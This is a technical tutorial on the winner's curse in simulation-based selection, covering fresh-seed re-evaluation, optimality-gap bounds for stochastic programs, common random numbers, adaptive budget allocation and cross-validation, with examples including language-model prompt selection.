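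Reporting only the results that pass a threshold causes larger errors. Suppose the chosen option truly adds 3 points, and the planner publishes the fresh estimate only if its 95% interval lies entirely above zero. With a standard error of 2.83, the estimate has to exceed 5.5 points, which happens about 18% of the time. The published estimates average 7.1 points, more than twice the true effect, even though the planner used fresh seeds.

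Zhang and colleagues compared two settings of one method, running each with three seeds. One setting scored 30.3, 16.2 and 17.1 on their memory test. Its average of 21.2 was practically the same as the other setting's 20.8, but the 30.3 run alone would have looked like a big improvement.

The protocol in *SimAuthor* (2026), a study of foundation models that write scientific simulators, guards against this. The researchers made three independent runs, picked the simulator with the best search score from each, and tested all three on recordings not used in the search. On one set of recordings, the simulators scored 0.61, 0.41 and 0.51. The study reports all three scores, with the median of 0.51 as the headline figure.

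### Bracketing the best option

Re-running the chosen option with fresh seeds gives an estimate that is, on average, no higher than the best option's true value, while the winner's original score is, on average, no lower. *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999) uses the two together to judge how far a chosen solution might be from the best one.

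A stochastic program is the problem of finding the decision with the best average payoff when payoffs depend on random events. For example, a freight company has to position its trucks before it knows the day's orders. There may be infinitely many possible decisions, so scoring them one at a time is impossible. The usual approach is to draw n random scenarios and have an algorithm find the decision with the best average payoff across them. This amounts to running every option on the same n seeds and picking the one with the highest average.

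Mak and colleagues state their results for minimising costs. Restated for maximising, they are:

- The highest average over the sample is, on average, at least as high as the value of the best decision.
- This optimistic error shrinks, or at least doesn't grow, as the sample gets larger.
- The average of the chosen decision over fresh scenarios is unbiased for that decision's value, so on average it is at most the value of the best decision.

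The optimistic bound follows from the same inequality as the winner's curse. It holds even if the possible decisions are whole numbers and the payoff is discontinuous, as long as the average payoff exists.

To see why a larger sample helps, take 101 scenarios. Leaving out each one in turn gives 101 samples of 100. The best decision over all 101 scenarios scores the same there as it does on average across the smaller samples. But each smaller sample has its own best decision, which does at least as well in that sample. So the highest score over 101 scenarios is never more than the average of the highest scores over 100. This is because it is easier to tailor a decision to scenarios known in advance when there are fewer of them.

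In the example with a spread of 2 points, the winner's selection score averages 54.35 and its fresh score averages 52.18, with the best option's average value, 53.08, between them. The average drop from the first score to the second equals the average winner's curse, which is never smaller than the average regret, so the drop is an upper bound on the average regret. This bound can be loose. With ten worthless options, the drop averages 3.08 points even though the regret is zero whichever option is chosen.

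To turn this into an interval, Mak and colleagues solved each problem on 30 separate batches of scenarios and averaged the 30 optimised values. They combined the 30 solutions into one candidate and estimated its cost on a much larger set of fresh scenarios. The difference between the two figures, plus a margin for the noise in each, gives an upper limit on the regret.

They tested the method on four problems. All four minimise cost, so the optimistic estimate is the lower one.

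| Problem | Decision | Average optimised cost | Candidate's cost on fresh scenarios | 95% interval for the regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB1 | where to place a fleet of vehicles | −17,548 | −17,661 | 0 to 328 |
| WRPM1 | how much generating capacity to add to a power system | 288,865 | 289,204 | 0 to 1,329 |
| 20TERM | where a freight carrier should station its vehicles | 253,446 | 254,425 | 0 to 2,616 |
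| SSN | how much capacity to add to a telecommunications network | 9.22 | 9.98 | 0 to 1.09 |

In three of the problems the estimates were in the expected order. In DB1 the candidate's estimate on fresh scenarios was better than the supposedly optimistic estimate. The bracket holds only on average, and the difference of 113 was well within the noise in the two estimates.

The interval is tight for the first three problems but not for SSN, where the upper limit is about 11% of the cost. SSN was also the slowest to check. Each batch needed 1,000 scenarios instead of 25, and the optimistic estimate of the best decision's cost took 2,443 minutes of computing time, about 20 times the 120 minutes needed to estimate the chosen decision's cost.

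Mak and colleagues also scored the candidate on the same scenarios as each batch's own best decision, so that both were subject to the same random variation. This narrowed the intervals to 28, 243, 187 and 0.77. But if the batches that measure the regret also produced the candidate, it fits their scenarios unusually well and the regret looks too small. So they first found a candidate on a separate sample, twice the size of a batch.

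Solving 30 optimisation problems to check one solution takes a lot of computation. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2005) gives a way to compute an interval for the regret from a single batch, and an example of how it can fail. In the example, restated here for maximising, the decision-maker picks a stake between −1 and 1 and earns the stake times a random number with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The best stake is 1 and the worst is −1. Suppose the candidate is −1, with a regret of 0.2. In 24% of batches of 50 scenarios, the random numbers average below zero, so −1 is the best stake in the batch. The estimated regret and the width of the interval are then both zero, although the candidate is the worst choice. An interval meant to contain the true regret 90% of the time therefore contains it at most 76% of the time. Bayraksan and Morton recommend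 larger samples or a second batch.

### Searches re-run in 2026

Several machine-learning studies from 2026 report both the score researchers used to pick a candidate and its score in a new run. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), the candidates are versions of a harness, the software that surrounds a language model and organises its work. Three versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the researchers accepted them, and 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when they measured them again.

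These drops are larger than picking the better of two candidates would explain. Each score averaged four runs, and a single run had a standard deviation of about 0.023, so picking the better of two equally good candidates would inflate the score by only about 0.006. The rest of each drop is probably due to the acceptance test, which also required a new version to look better than the current one.

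In one search from the same study, the researchers did not re-measure a version with a lucky score, and that score became the standard for later versions. The next eight candidates failed to beat it, though all were within the noise. The researchers now re-measure every accepted version before judging the next one, and report only the new scores.

Zhang and colleagues searched for ways to stop a language model from forgetting as it learned 100 sets of facts one after another. The score was the percentage of facts the model could still recall at the end. They started with 90 combinations of techniques, ran three seeds of each, and dropped the weaker ones after 10, 20 and 50 sets. In the test with random strings of characters, the search selected a combination that had scored 23.4. When they retrained it for the final evaluation, it scored 18.5. Another combination, which had scored 22.4 in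 the search, got the highest final score, 23.2.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to picking the highest of many noisy scores. The order of the 100 sets also changed between the search and the final evaluation, but they argue that this did not contribute to the fall, because the strings are random and no order is special. That rules out a lasting advantage from a particular order, but a combination could still have been lucky with the one order used in the search, and a new run removes that luck too.

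Three seeds also leave a lot of noise in the final scores. The final runs of the two combinations had standard deviations of 2.8 and 4.2 points, so the 4.7-point difference between them has a standard error of about 2.9. The 23.2 is also the highest score among the 21 methods compared, so it is probably a little too high.

Metoyer's searches give the most puzzling result. Each candidate was a reward function described by twelve numbers, and its score measured how quickly agents trained with it learned two small puzzle games. One search drew 120 candidates at random, and the other chose 120 using CMA-ES, an algorithm that concentrates on regions where earlier candidates scored well. Both searches scored each candidate on three seeds per game. Metoyer then re-ran the top three candidates from each search on ten fresh seeds per game.

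| Search | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

In the search, every CMA-ES finalist ranked above every random one. The fresh seeds reversed this completely.

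The drops in the CMA-ES scores are about as large as the winner's curse would produce. The spread of the agents' results in Metoyer's final evaluation suggests that a search score had a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.06, so picking the best of 120 equally good candidates would inflate its score by 0.10 to 0.15. Many CMA-ES candidates probably were about equally good, because the algorithm kept sampling close to its early successes. Random candidates differ more in quality, so the curse should be weaker for them. That would explain smaller drops, but not why all three of their scores rose.

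Metoyer suggests two other explanations but tested neither. First, all candidates in a batch shared the same three seeds per game, so a whole batch could have drawn easy or hard seeds. Second, the computing service assigned different types of processor, and the same seed gives slightly different results on different types. The rise of 0.108 could also be noise, although it is more than two standard errors.

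Metoyer kept the candidate with the highest fresh score from each search, so those scores were now subject to selection bias too. For the final evaluation, Metoyer ran both candidates on 20 more seeds per game. Averaged over the two games, the CMA-ES candidate scored 0.593, almost the same as its earlier 0.596, while the random-search candidate fell from 0.632 to 0.581. Picking the best of three accounts for about 0.02 of that fall, and noise could account for the rest. The ranking had reversed again, but the difference was too small for Metoyer's tests to detect on either game.

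## Running every option on the same seeds, and dividing the budget

Metoyer scored every candidate in a batch on the same three seeds per game. Simulation researchers call running every option on the same seeds *common random numbers*. It makes comparisons within a batch fairer, because no candidate can win by drawing easier games than its rivals. However, one easy seed could have raised the scores of the whole batch, which would mislead anyone comparing candidates from different batches.

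In a road simulator, the seed might determine who drives where and when. On one seed, half the city happens to set out at 8:05, and every signal plan does badly. If the planner tests plan A on that seed and plan B on an easier one, B looks better than it is. If the planner tests both plans on that seed, the heavy traffic lowers both scores, and its effect mostly cancels in the difference between them.

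### How much noise cancels

For any two scores X and Y,

variance of (X − Y) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y

The covariance measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. With separate seeds it is zero. With shared seeds it is usually positive, and the last term then reduces the variance of the difference. If both scores have standard error s and their correlation is ρ (rho), then

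standard error of the difference = s × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

In the example, s is 2 points, and the difference between the winner's and the baseline's held-out scores had a standard error of 2.83. A correlation of 0.75 between the two scores halves that to 1.41. Estimating the effect to within 1 point then takes about 770 rollouts each for the winner and the baseline instead of 3,100.

Shared seeds also reduce the winner's curse. Each score's luck has a part that all the options share and a part of its own. The shared part moves all ten scores up or down together, so it can't affect which option wins. At a correlation of 0.75, the shared part accounts for three quarters of the variance, and the standard deviation of each option's own luck is 2 × √0.25 = 1 point. The best of ten worthless options then scores 1.54 × 1 = 1.54 points too high on average, half the previous 3.08. The rest remains because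 the planner still picks the option with the best luck of its own.

| Correlation between options | Standard error of a held-out effect | Overstatement, ten worthless options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 3.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| 0.75 | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Shared seeds also improve the choice. If the options' values have a standard deviation of 2 points, a correlation of 0.75 between their scores improves it as much as quadrupling the rollouts would, cutting regret from 0.90 to 0.32 points. But each score still has a standard error of 2 points, because it includes the luck that all the options share. A planner who uses shared seeds should therefore report the winner's lead over the baseline, not its raw score.

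These figures assume normal noise. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved limits for noise of any shape. By their formula, the average overstatement for ten options with a standard error of 2 is at most 5.7 points if the scores are uncorrelated and at most 2.85 if every pair has a correlation of 0.75, so the worst case halves as well.

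### Which rollouts may share seeds

The rule is to share seeds across options, but never between selection and held-out rollouts, because reused seeds would preserve the winner's own luck.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Split-Gate Pooled-Evidence Stochastic-Rollout Scheduling for Timely Progressive Edge Inference*, built this rule into a scheduler that decides which device may use a shared wireless link next. At each planning step, it samples up to 64 possible futures and simulates five candidate rules and two fallback rules in each. It then picks one candidate and one fallback and simulates only those two in 64 new futures, using the same futures for both. It uses the candidate only if it does sufficiently better than the fallback in the new futures. The first stage takes up to 448 rollouts and the second only 128. On 30 unused seeds, the scheduler completed 4.27% more jobs on time than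 its strongest simpler competitor, though that figure measures the whole scheduler, not the seed rule alone.

### When sharing a seed does not share the luck

Giving two runs the same seed guarantees only that they start from the same sequence of random numbers. Most epidemic simulators take every number from a single sequence, in order. Suppose a vaccine prevents one simulated infection. The program then uses the number that would have set the length of that person's illness to decide something about someone else. From then on, the runs with and without the vaccine can differ in ways unrelated to the vaccine.

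*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) solves this by giving each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers. The program moves every stream to a known position at the start of each time step, and each simulated person always reads from the same place in the stream. A person therefore gets the same number for the same decision at the same time step in every run with the same seed, whatever happens to anyone else.

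They tested the method on a package of care that prevents 60% of maternal deaths from bleeding after childbirth. They ran 250 seeds per scenario, with 100,000 simulated people in each run. The ordinary single-sequence simulator also used matching seeds, so the comparison isolates the benefit of keeping the draws aligned. When the package reached 10% of mothers, the new method needed 38 times fewer rollouts for the same standard error. At 90% it needed only 3 times fewer, because a large intervention changes so many lives that the two runs really do diverge.

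The saving also shrinks as the simulated period gets longer. In their model of an HIV prevention programme, the saving for infections averted was 24-fold after 5 years, 2.3-fold after 20 and 1.4-fold after 50. Shared seeds are therefore likely to help much less when comparing drastic interventions over decades than when comparing small changes over a few years.

In a simulator built on a language model, the seed may not control the run, because a model reached over the internet might not return the same reply to the same request. The planner can still keep whatever they control the same across options, such as the simulated users' profiles and opening posts. To see how much that helps, they can run one option twice on each of several seeds. The correlation between the two runs is the share of the variance that the seed controls. If that share is 0.3 for each of two options, the correlation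 between those options can't exceed 0.3.

Sharing seeds can also make a comparison less precise. Suppose one plan relies on trains and another on roads, and the seed determines whether the trains or the roads fail. The plans' scores are then negatively correlated, and at a correlation of −0.5 the standard error of their difference rises from 2.83 to 3.46.

For a simple difference between two averages, the planner can measure the gain from shared seeds without running the simulation again. Adding the variances of the two options' outcomes gives the variance that separate seeds would have produced, and the planner can compare it with the variance of the paired differences. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) repeats a textbook claim that the only way to measure the gain is to run the simulation again without shared seeds, which isn't necessary in this case.

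### Twenty-two seeds in a simulated economy

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, made this comparison in TaxAI, a simulated economy of 100 households and a government that all learn by trial and error. In one version the government could set taxes and spending, and in the other it could also pay every household a universal basic income. Sharma trained and evaluated both versions on the same 22 seeds, which took 44 runs, and did this for each of three government objectives.

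When the government pursued both output and equality, the two versions' results had a correlation of 0.993 for output per person and 0.963 for wealth inequality. The table gives the estimated effects of the basic income under that objective. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one household has everything.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, treated as unpaired |
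|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Output per person (× 100,000) | −0.942 | −3.142 to 1.257 | −23.051 to 21.165 |
| Tax as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

For wealth inequality, the unpaired interval is 4.6 times as wide as the paired one, so a study with separate seeds would need roughly 20 times as many runs to get an equally narrow interval. Without pairing, a planner could not tell whether the basic income had reduced inequality.

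The gain from pairing depends on the outcome and the objective. When the government pursued output alone, the correlation for wealth inequality was only 0.681, and the paired interval was 1.7 times narrower than the unpaired one but still included zero. Sharma compared only two versions in one simulator, so these runs show how much more precise pairing makes an estimate, but not how much it reduces the winner's curse.

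### A hundred prompts that behave like a few

Prompt selection provides evidence about the curse itself. A developer writes many candidate prompts for a language model, scores them all on the same test questions, which correspond to seeds, and keeps the best.

Viakhirev and colleagues compared two ways to use 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, to choose among eight configurations of one language model. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.09 percentage points on average. When each answered eight questions of its own, the average excess was 18.87 points. Adding the regret, which is how far the winner's true accuracy falls below the best configuration's, gives a winner's curse of 3.5 points with shared questions and 21.4 points with separate ones.

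Sharing accounts for only part of that difference. The shared design needs 512 answers and the separate one 64, and having eight times as many questions per configuration cuts the noise by a factor of 2.8 by itself. The comparison suits a developer who is short of questions. For a planner, seeds are free and rollouts cost money, so the benefit of sharing is smaller than in this comparison.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) used larger pools, of 105 to 111 prompts, on three text-classification tasks with two small language models. The experiment recorded which questions each prompt got right, then repeatedly drew up to 100 prompts and between 20 and 200 questions, picked the prompt that scored highest on those questions, and compared its score with its true accuracy. The overstatement grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number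 of questions. It reached 8.8 percentage points for 100 prompts and 100 questions on Subj, a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

Two methods estimated that the whole pool had the same effect as only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates. Prompts written by a language model were the most alike, each adding only 0.017 to 0.041 of an independent candidate, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for handwritten prompts and paraphrases. The study describes correlation as inflating the curse, but an effective count so far below the actual number of candidates implies that correlation shrinks it.

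The effective count also fits poorly with the overstatement of 0.088. An accuracy measured on 100 questions has a standard error of at most 0.05, so 0.088 is at least 1.76 standard errors. About 16 independent candidates would produce an overstatement that large, while three or four would produce only about one standard error. The formula behind the count may be the reason. Many researchers approximate m(k), the average of the highest of k normal draws, by √(2 ln k), which is much too high for small k. With that approximation, 3.5 candidates would produce 1.58 standard errors, which is much closer to 1.76.

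The same approximation can make correlation look stronger than it is. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) considers nine prompts that are no better than the original, tested on 100 questions. It uses √(2 ln k) to put the best one's apparent gain at about 3.8 points, but the median in an empirical check was 2.6. The approximation accounts for nearly all of this gap, because the exact m(9) gives 2.7 for independent prompts. With three prompts, the approximation gave 3.4, the check gave 1.9 and the exact calculation gives 2.0. Neither case shows any clear sign that correlation made the prompts act like fewer.

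### Dividing 1,000 rollouts

Now suppose the planner can run 1,000 rollouts for the ten options, whose values have a standard deviation of 2 points. For simplicity, assume the baseline's value is known to be 50. The planner has to decide how to divide the rollouts between choosing an option and measuring the chosen one. The table gives the winner's average value in points above 50, for separate seeds and for shared seeds with a correlation of 0.75.

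| Selection rollouts | Fresh rollouts | Winner's value, separate seeds | Winner's value, shared seeds | Standard error of the fresh estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per option | none | 2.18 | 2.75 | no unbiased estimate |
| 95 per option | 50, winner only | 2.15 | 2.74 | 2.83 |
| 80 per option | 200, winner only | 2.05 | 2.69 | 1.41 |
| 50 per option | 50 for every option | 1.78 | 2.51 | 2.83 |

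Using the whole budget for selection gives the best choice on average, but the planner's only estimate of that choice's value is an inflated score. Setting aside 200 rollouts for the winner lowers the average value of the chosen option by 0.13 points when the options run on separate seeds, but it gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1.41.

Splitting every option's rollouts in half is much worse. It gives the same standard error as the plan in the second row, which needs only 50 fresh rollouts, but it picks a winner worth 0.37 points less. The split's other 450 fresh rollouts go to losing options and provide no information about the winner. New rollouts should therefore go to the winner alone, or to the winner and the baseline if the baseline's value is also uncertain. If those two share seeds and their results have a correlation of 0.75, the 200 fresh rollouts can be divided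 evenly between them, and the estimated effect still has a standard error of 1.41.

Halving makes more sense when the planner has a fixed set of rollouts and can't run more. Swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates then recovers some of the lost precision, which is the idea behind cross-validation.

*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies a system in which a language model generates several answers, a noisy judge scores each one K times, and the answer with the highest average is returned. The paper proves that the stored scores can give an unbiased estimate of the selected answer's quality, whatever the shape of the noise, only if the selection rule uses fewer than K scores per answer. With one fresh score for the winner, the rule can use all K. In the planner's case, a 1,001st rollout would give an unbiased estimate for the option chosen with all 1,000. That estimate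 would have a standard error of 20 points, which is too noisy to use alone, but someone evaluating a selection rule over thousands of separate decisions can average out the noise.

More selection rollouts usually improve the choice, but Shah and Li give a case in which they make it worse. Two options are worth 0 and 0.5, and each score is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. With one score each, the worse option wins only if its score is too high and the other's is too low, which happens 25% of the time. With two scores each, it wins 31% of the time, because it can win with one high and one low score if both of the better option's scores are low.

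Dividing the budget also means choosing how many options to try. With 1,000 selection rollouts and separate seeds, the winner's value peaks at about 2.2 points with roughly 15 options and falls to 1.5 with 100. With shared seeds and a correlation of 0.75, it peaks at about 3.1 with roughly 30 options. Shared seeds make a wider search worthwhile because they cancel noise, provided that the extra options vary as much as the first ten. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* reports a related pattern. Using almost the whole budget for more questions worked best on tasks where accuracy was already near its ceiling, while trying more prompts continued to help on a task with room to improve.

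### Sending rollouts to the close contenders

The plans above give every option the same number of selection rollouts. Ranking-and-selection methods spend fewer on options that are clearly behind and more on those that might still win. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Static and Dynamic Optimization for Ranking and Selection*, present a standard formula. Except for the best option, which has its own formula, each option gets rollouts in proportion to

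(standard deviation of its rollouts / its gap behind the best option)²

An option that is twice as noisy gets four times as many rollouts, and so does one that is half as far behind the best. The best option gets at least as many as any other equally noisy option, because every comparison involves it.

One of their test problems has ten options worth 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0, with a standard deviation of 6 per rollout and a budget of 500 rollouts. The formula gives about 200 rollouts to the best option, 195 to the second-best and 48 to the third. The other seven share the remaining 56 or so.

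The planner doesn't know the gaps in advance, so it has to estimate them as it goes. The version that did best in this test first gives each option 10 rollouts. It then uses the scores to estimate the ideal shares, gives the next rollout to the option furthest below its share, and updates the estimates. This beat equal allocation at every budget. A fixed allocation computed from the true values did worse than equal allocation until the budget reached about 400. Such formulas are designed for very large budgets, and with a small one they probably give the middling options so few rollouts that one of those options can win by luck.

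*Getting to "Rate-Optimal" in Ranking & Selection* (Avci, Nelson and Wächter, 2023) describes *top-two Thompson sampling*, which needs no formula for each option's share of the budget. The program draws a plausible value for each option, given the rollouts so far. Half the time it simulates the option with the best value. Otherwise it redraws until a different option has the best value and simulates that one. Clearly inferior options almost never have the best value, so they get few rollouts. *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to choosing a language model's instructions and settings. A judge compares two configurations at a time, and the procedure concentrates on the most informative comparisons.

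Many of these methods, including those that Avci and colleagues compare, assume that every option has its own seeds. *Ranking and Selection* (2014) presents a procedure designed for shared seeds, which is more efficient when the options' outcomes are positively correlated.

Uneven allocation also changes the bias. If the planner allocates rollouts based on earlier scores, even the score of an option named in advance is biased. Suppose two options are both worth 50, and the planner runs 50 rollouts of each, then gives 100 more to whichever is ahead. The new rollouts dilute the leader's early good luck, but the other option gets no new rollouts to dilute its early bad luck. On average, an option named in advance therefore scores 0.5 points too low, and the final winner scores 0.8 points too high, compared with 1.1 if both options had received 100 rollouts.

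The bias can also be larger than under equal allocation. An option that wins after only 10 rollouts has a standard error of 6.3 points, so its score could be far too high. The formula for the overstatement doesn't apply here, because it assumed that all the options had the same standard error and that the planner chose the number of rollouts before seeing any scores. The average of fresh rollouts of the winner is still unbiased, however the planner divided the selection rollouts.

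## Cross-validation when new rollouts are costly

Running the winner again on fresh seeds is the best check when it is feasible. But the computing budget may be gone, each run may take days, or the "rollouts" may be real customers in an experiment that has ended. The planner must then use a fixed set of results both to choose an option and to evaluate that choice. Cross-validation uses every rollout for both purposes, but never evaluates a choice on the same rollouts that were used to make it.

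### The procedure

1. Divide the rollouts of every option into K groups of equal size. If the options share seeds, keep all the rollouts of a seed in the same group.
2. Set one group aside and find the option with the highest average over the other K − 1 groups.
3. Record that option's average in the group set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group has had its turn.
5. Average the K recorded numbers. This is the cross-validated estimate.
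6. Choose the option to adopt by its score over all the rollouts.

The condition in step 1 applies the earlier rule that selection and held-out rollouts must never share seeds.

Here is the procedure for three options with four rollouts each, in two groups (invented numbers):

| Option | Group 1 | Group 1 average | Group 2 | Group 2 average | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58, 54 | 56 | 45, 47 | 46 | 51 |
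| B | 49, 55 | 52 | 56, 52 | 54 | 53 |
| C | 47, 45 | 46 | 50, 50 | 50 | 48 |

With group 1 set aside, B has the highest average in group 2, and it averages 52 in group 1. With group 2 set aside, A has the highest average in group 1, and it averages 46 in group 2. The cross-validated estimate is (52 + 46) / 2 = 49. B has the highest average over all four rollouts, 53, so the planner adopts B and reports 49.

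Half of that 49 comes from option A, which the planner will not use, so the 49 is not quite an estimate of B's value.

### What the average estimates

Each recorded number is a held-out score because the choice in that turn depended only on the other groups, which ran on different seeds. The proof for fresh rollouts therefore applies, and the recorded number equals, on average, the value of the option chosen in that turn. The K numbers depend on each other, since every group helps to make the other groups' choices. But the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent, so the final estimate has no winner's curse either.

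Cross-validation estimates the average value of the option the planner would choose with (K − 1)/K of the rollouts. Statisticians interpret cross-validation of predictive models in a similar way. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains that the cross-validated error belongs to the algorithm that builds the model, not to one specific model. *Estimating misclassification error* advises against using cross-validation to judge one particular trained classifier.

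In the running example, with a spread of 2 points between the ten options, the option chosen using all 100 rollouts of each is worth 2.18 points more than the baseline on average, and the option chosen using 50 is worth 1.78 more. Cross-validation with two groups chooses using 50 rollouts of each option, so its estimate averages 1.78, which is 0.40 too low for the option the planner will use. The winner's own score is 2.18 points too high on average.

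The planner could avoid the 0.40 error by adopting group 1's choice and reporting its score in group 2. But this is the half-and-half split described earlier, and the adopted option would be worth 0.40 less.

Cross-validation removes the winner's curse only on average over many exercises, and its estimate can be badly wrong when the same option wins every turn. In that case, the procedure averages the option's results over all the groups, which gives exactly its original score, with no correction. With ten worthless options and two groups, the same option wins in both halves one time in ten, and the estimate is then 4.4 points too high on average. In the other nine cases it averages 0.5 points too low, because each half's winner lost in the other half. These errors cancel over many exercises, but the same option winning every turn doesn't prove that its score is free of luck.

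### More groups

With more groups, each choice uses more rollouts, so the estimate gets closer to the value of the option the planner will adopt, but it also gets noisier. The table still uses ten options with 100 rollouts each. The third and fourth columns assume that the options' values have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the last assumes that all ten have a value of zero.

| Groups | Rollouts per option behind each choice | Average estimate | Shortfall from the adopted option's 2.18 | Standard error, worthless options |
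|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.78 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 80 | 2.05 | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 90 | 2.12 | 0.06 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 99 | 2.17 | 0.01 | 5.2 |

The last row is *leave-one-out* cross-validation, in which each group holds a single rollout of each option. Its standard error is large because of near ties. Suppose two options are exactly tied for first place over all 100 rollouts. Whichever does better on the rollout set aside must be behind on the other 99, so the other is selected. The score therefore always comes from the option that did worse on that rollout, and the estimate falls about 11 points below their common score. When one option has a clear lead, it is selected every time, and the estimate is its average over all 100 rollouts, including any luck that helped put it first. The leave-one-out estimate is usually somewhat too high and occasionally far too low.

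This noise depends on how close the options are in value. If one option is so much better than the others that it is always selected, the standard error is 2 points for any number of groups.

Textbooks often warn that using more groups in cross-validation makes the estimate noisier, because the sets used for choosing overlap more. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) call this misleading in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*. For cross-validation of a predictive model, they prove that under certain conditions the main part of the variance doesn't depend on the number of groups. Under further conditions, leave-one-out has the smallest variance. In their simulation with 250 observations and a smooth prediction method, the variance of two of their three accuracy measures fell steadily from two groups to leave-one-out.

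One of their conditions is that effects depending jointly on several observations contribute little to the variance. Picking the highest of several nearly equal scores probably violates it, since whether one rollout changes the choice depends on all the others. So their result is a good guide for a model that changes only slightly when one observation is removed, but a poor one for a planner whose top options have nearly equal scores.

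#### Why intervals are hard

A planner with 100 held-out outcomes might divide their standard deviation, about 20 points, by √100 to get a standard error of 2 points. For ten worthless options, this is slightly too small with two groups and far too small with 100 groups, where the true standard error is 5.2 points. The calculation treats the outcomes as independent, but they are dependent because the rollouts that score one turn's winner also helped to choose the winners of other turns.

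O'Connell and Speiser cite a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that, without further assumptions about the data, the held-out results of a single run of cross-validation can't give an unbiased estimate of its variance. They also cite Bates and colleagues, who showed that simple confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should.

Repeating the procedure with the same rollouts divided into new random groups doesn't solve this. Averaging the repeats removes the noise from how the rollouts were grouped, but the spread between repeats measures only that noise. It doesn't measure how much the answer would change with a new set of rollouts, which is usually the larger source of variation. One remaining approach is to build an artificial population that resembles the data, draw many new datasets from it and run the whole procedure on each. The accuracy of the resulting interval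 depends on how closely the artificial population matches the real one.

### Estimating the value of the best option

Some planners want to know the value of the best of the ten options so they can decide whether the list is worth refining. Van Hasselt's *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) compares two estimates of this value, the highest score and the cross-validated estimate. The highest score is too high on average.

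Cross-validation's estimate of the best option's value is too low on average. In each turn, every option has some probability of being chosen, and the expected value of the recorded number is the average of the options' true values, weighted by those probabilities. This average can't exceed the largest true value, and it equals that value only if options below the best are never chosen. This happens, for example, when all the options are equally good. Cross-validation is then unbiased, while the highest score has its largest upward bias.

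In general, no formula can estimate the best option's value from a fixed number of noisy rollouts without bias. Suppose option A is worth exactly 50 and option B's value rises from 48 to 52. The value of the better option stays at 50 until B reaches 50, then rises point for point with B, so its graph against B's value has a sharp corner at 50. The average estimate from any such formula can be plotted on the same graph. With normal noise, the probabilities of the possible outcomes change smoothly as B's value rises, so this second curve is smooth. A smooth curve has no corners, so the two curves must differ somewhere, and the formula is biased for those values of B.

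Van Hasselt credits the proof for two normal distributions to Blumenthal and Cohen, and its extension to any number of options and many other distributions to Dhariyal, Sharma and Krishnamoorthy (1985). Blumenthal and Cohen left unbiased estimation for later in *Estimation of the Larger Translation Parameter* (1968), and settled the normal case in another paper that year.

The argument holds only if the number of rollouts is fixed in advance. *Online Learning of Noisy Data with Kernels* (2010) describes a technique from the 1960s that draws a random number of samples and can estimate many curved functions without bias. But the estimate and the number of samples can both have finite variance only if the function has no corners. The value of the better option has a corner, so this technique can't give an unbiased estimate of it with both variances finite.

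#### When cross-validation is further off than the highest score

Cross-validation's bias is always downward, but it can be larger than the upward bias of the winner's score. In the running example, the winner's score is on average 1.27 points above the best option's value, and the cross-validation estimate with two groups is 1.30 points below it. With ten groups, the shortfall is 0.96, and no number of groups can bring it much below 0.90, the regret of choosing with all 100 rollouts.

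Van Hasselt simulated estimating the click rate of a website's best advertisement. The site divided 300,000 visitors equally among ads whose true click rates were evenly spaced between 2% and 5%. With 30 ads, the highest observed rate was the most accurate estimate, and even leave-one-out cross-validation had a larger bias. With 3,000 ads, each was shown to only 100 visitors, and the highest observed rate became the least accurate estimate.

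Van Hasselt also tried a reversed form of cross-validation, which chooses on one group and scores on all the others. This makes the score less noisy but the choice worse. In the extreme version, the choice uses only one visitor per ad, so it picks among the ads that happened to get a click. Those ads have an average true click rate of about 3.7%, against 5% for the best ad, which accounts for the error of roughly 1.3 percentage points that van Hasselt found with any number of ads. That was by far the worst result with 30 ads but almost the best with 3,000, because the other methods did worse with more ads.

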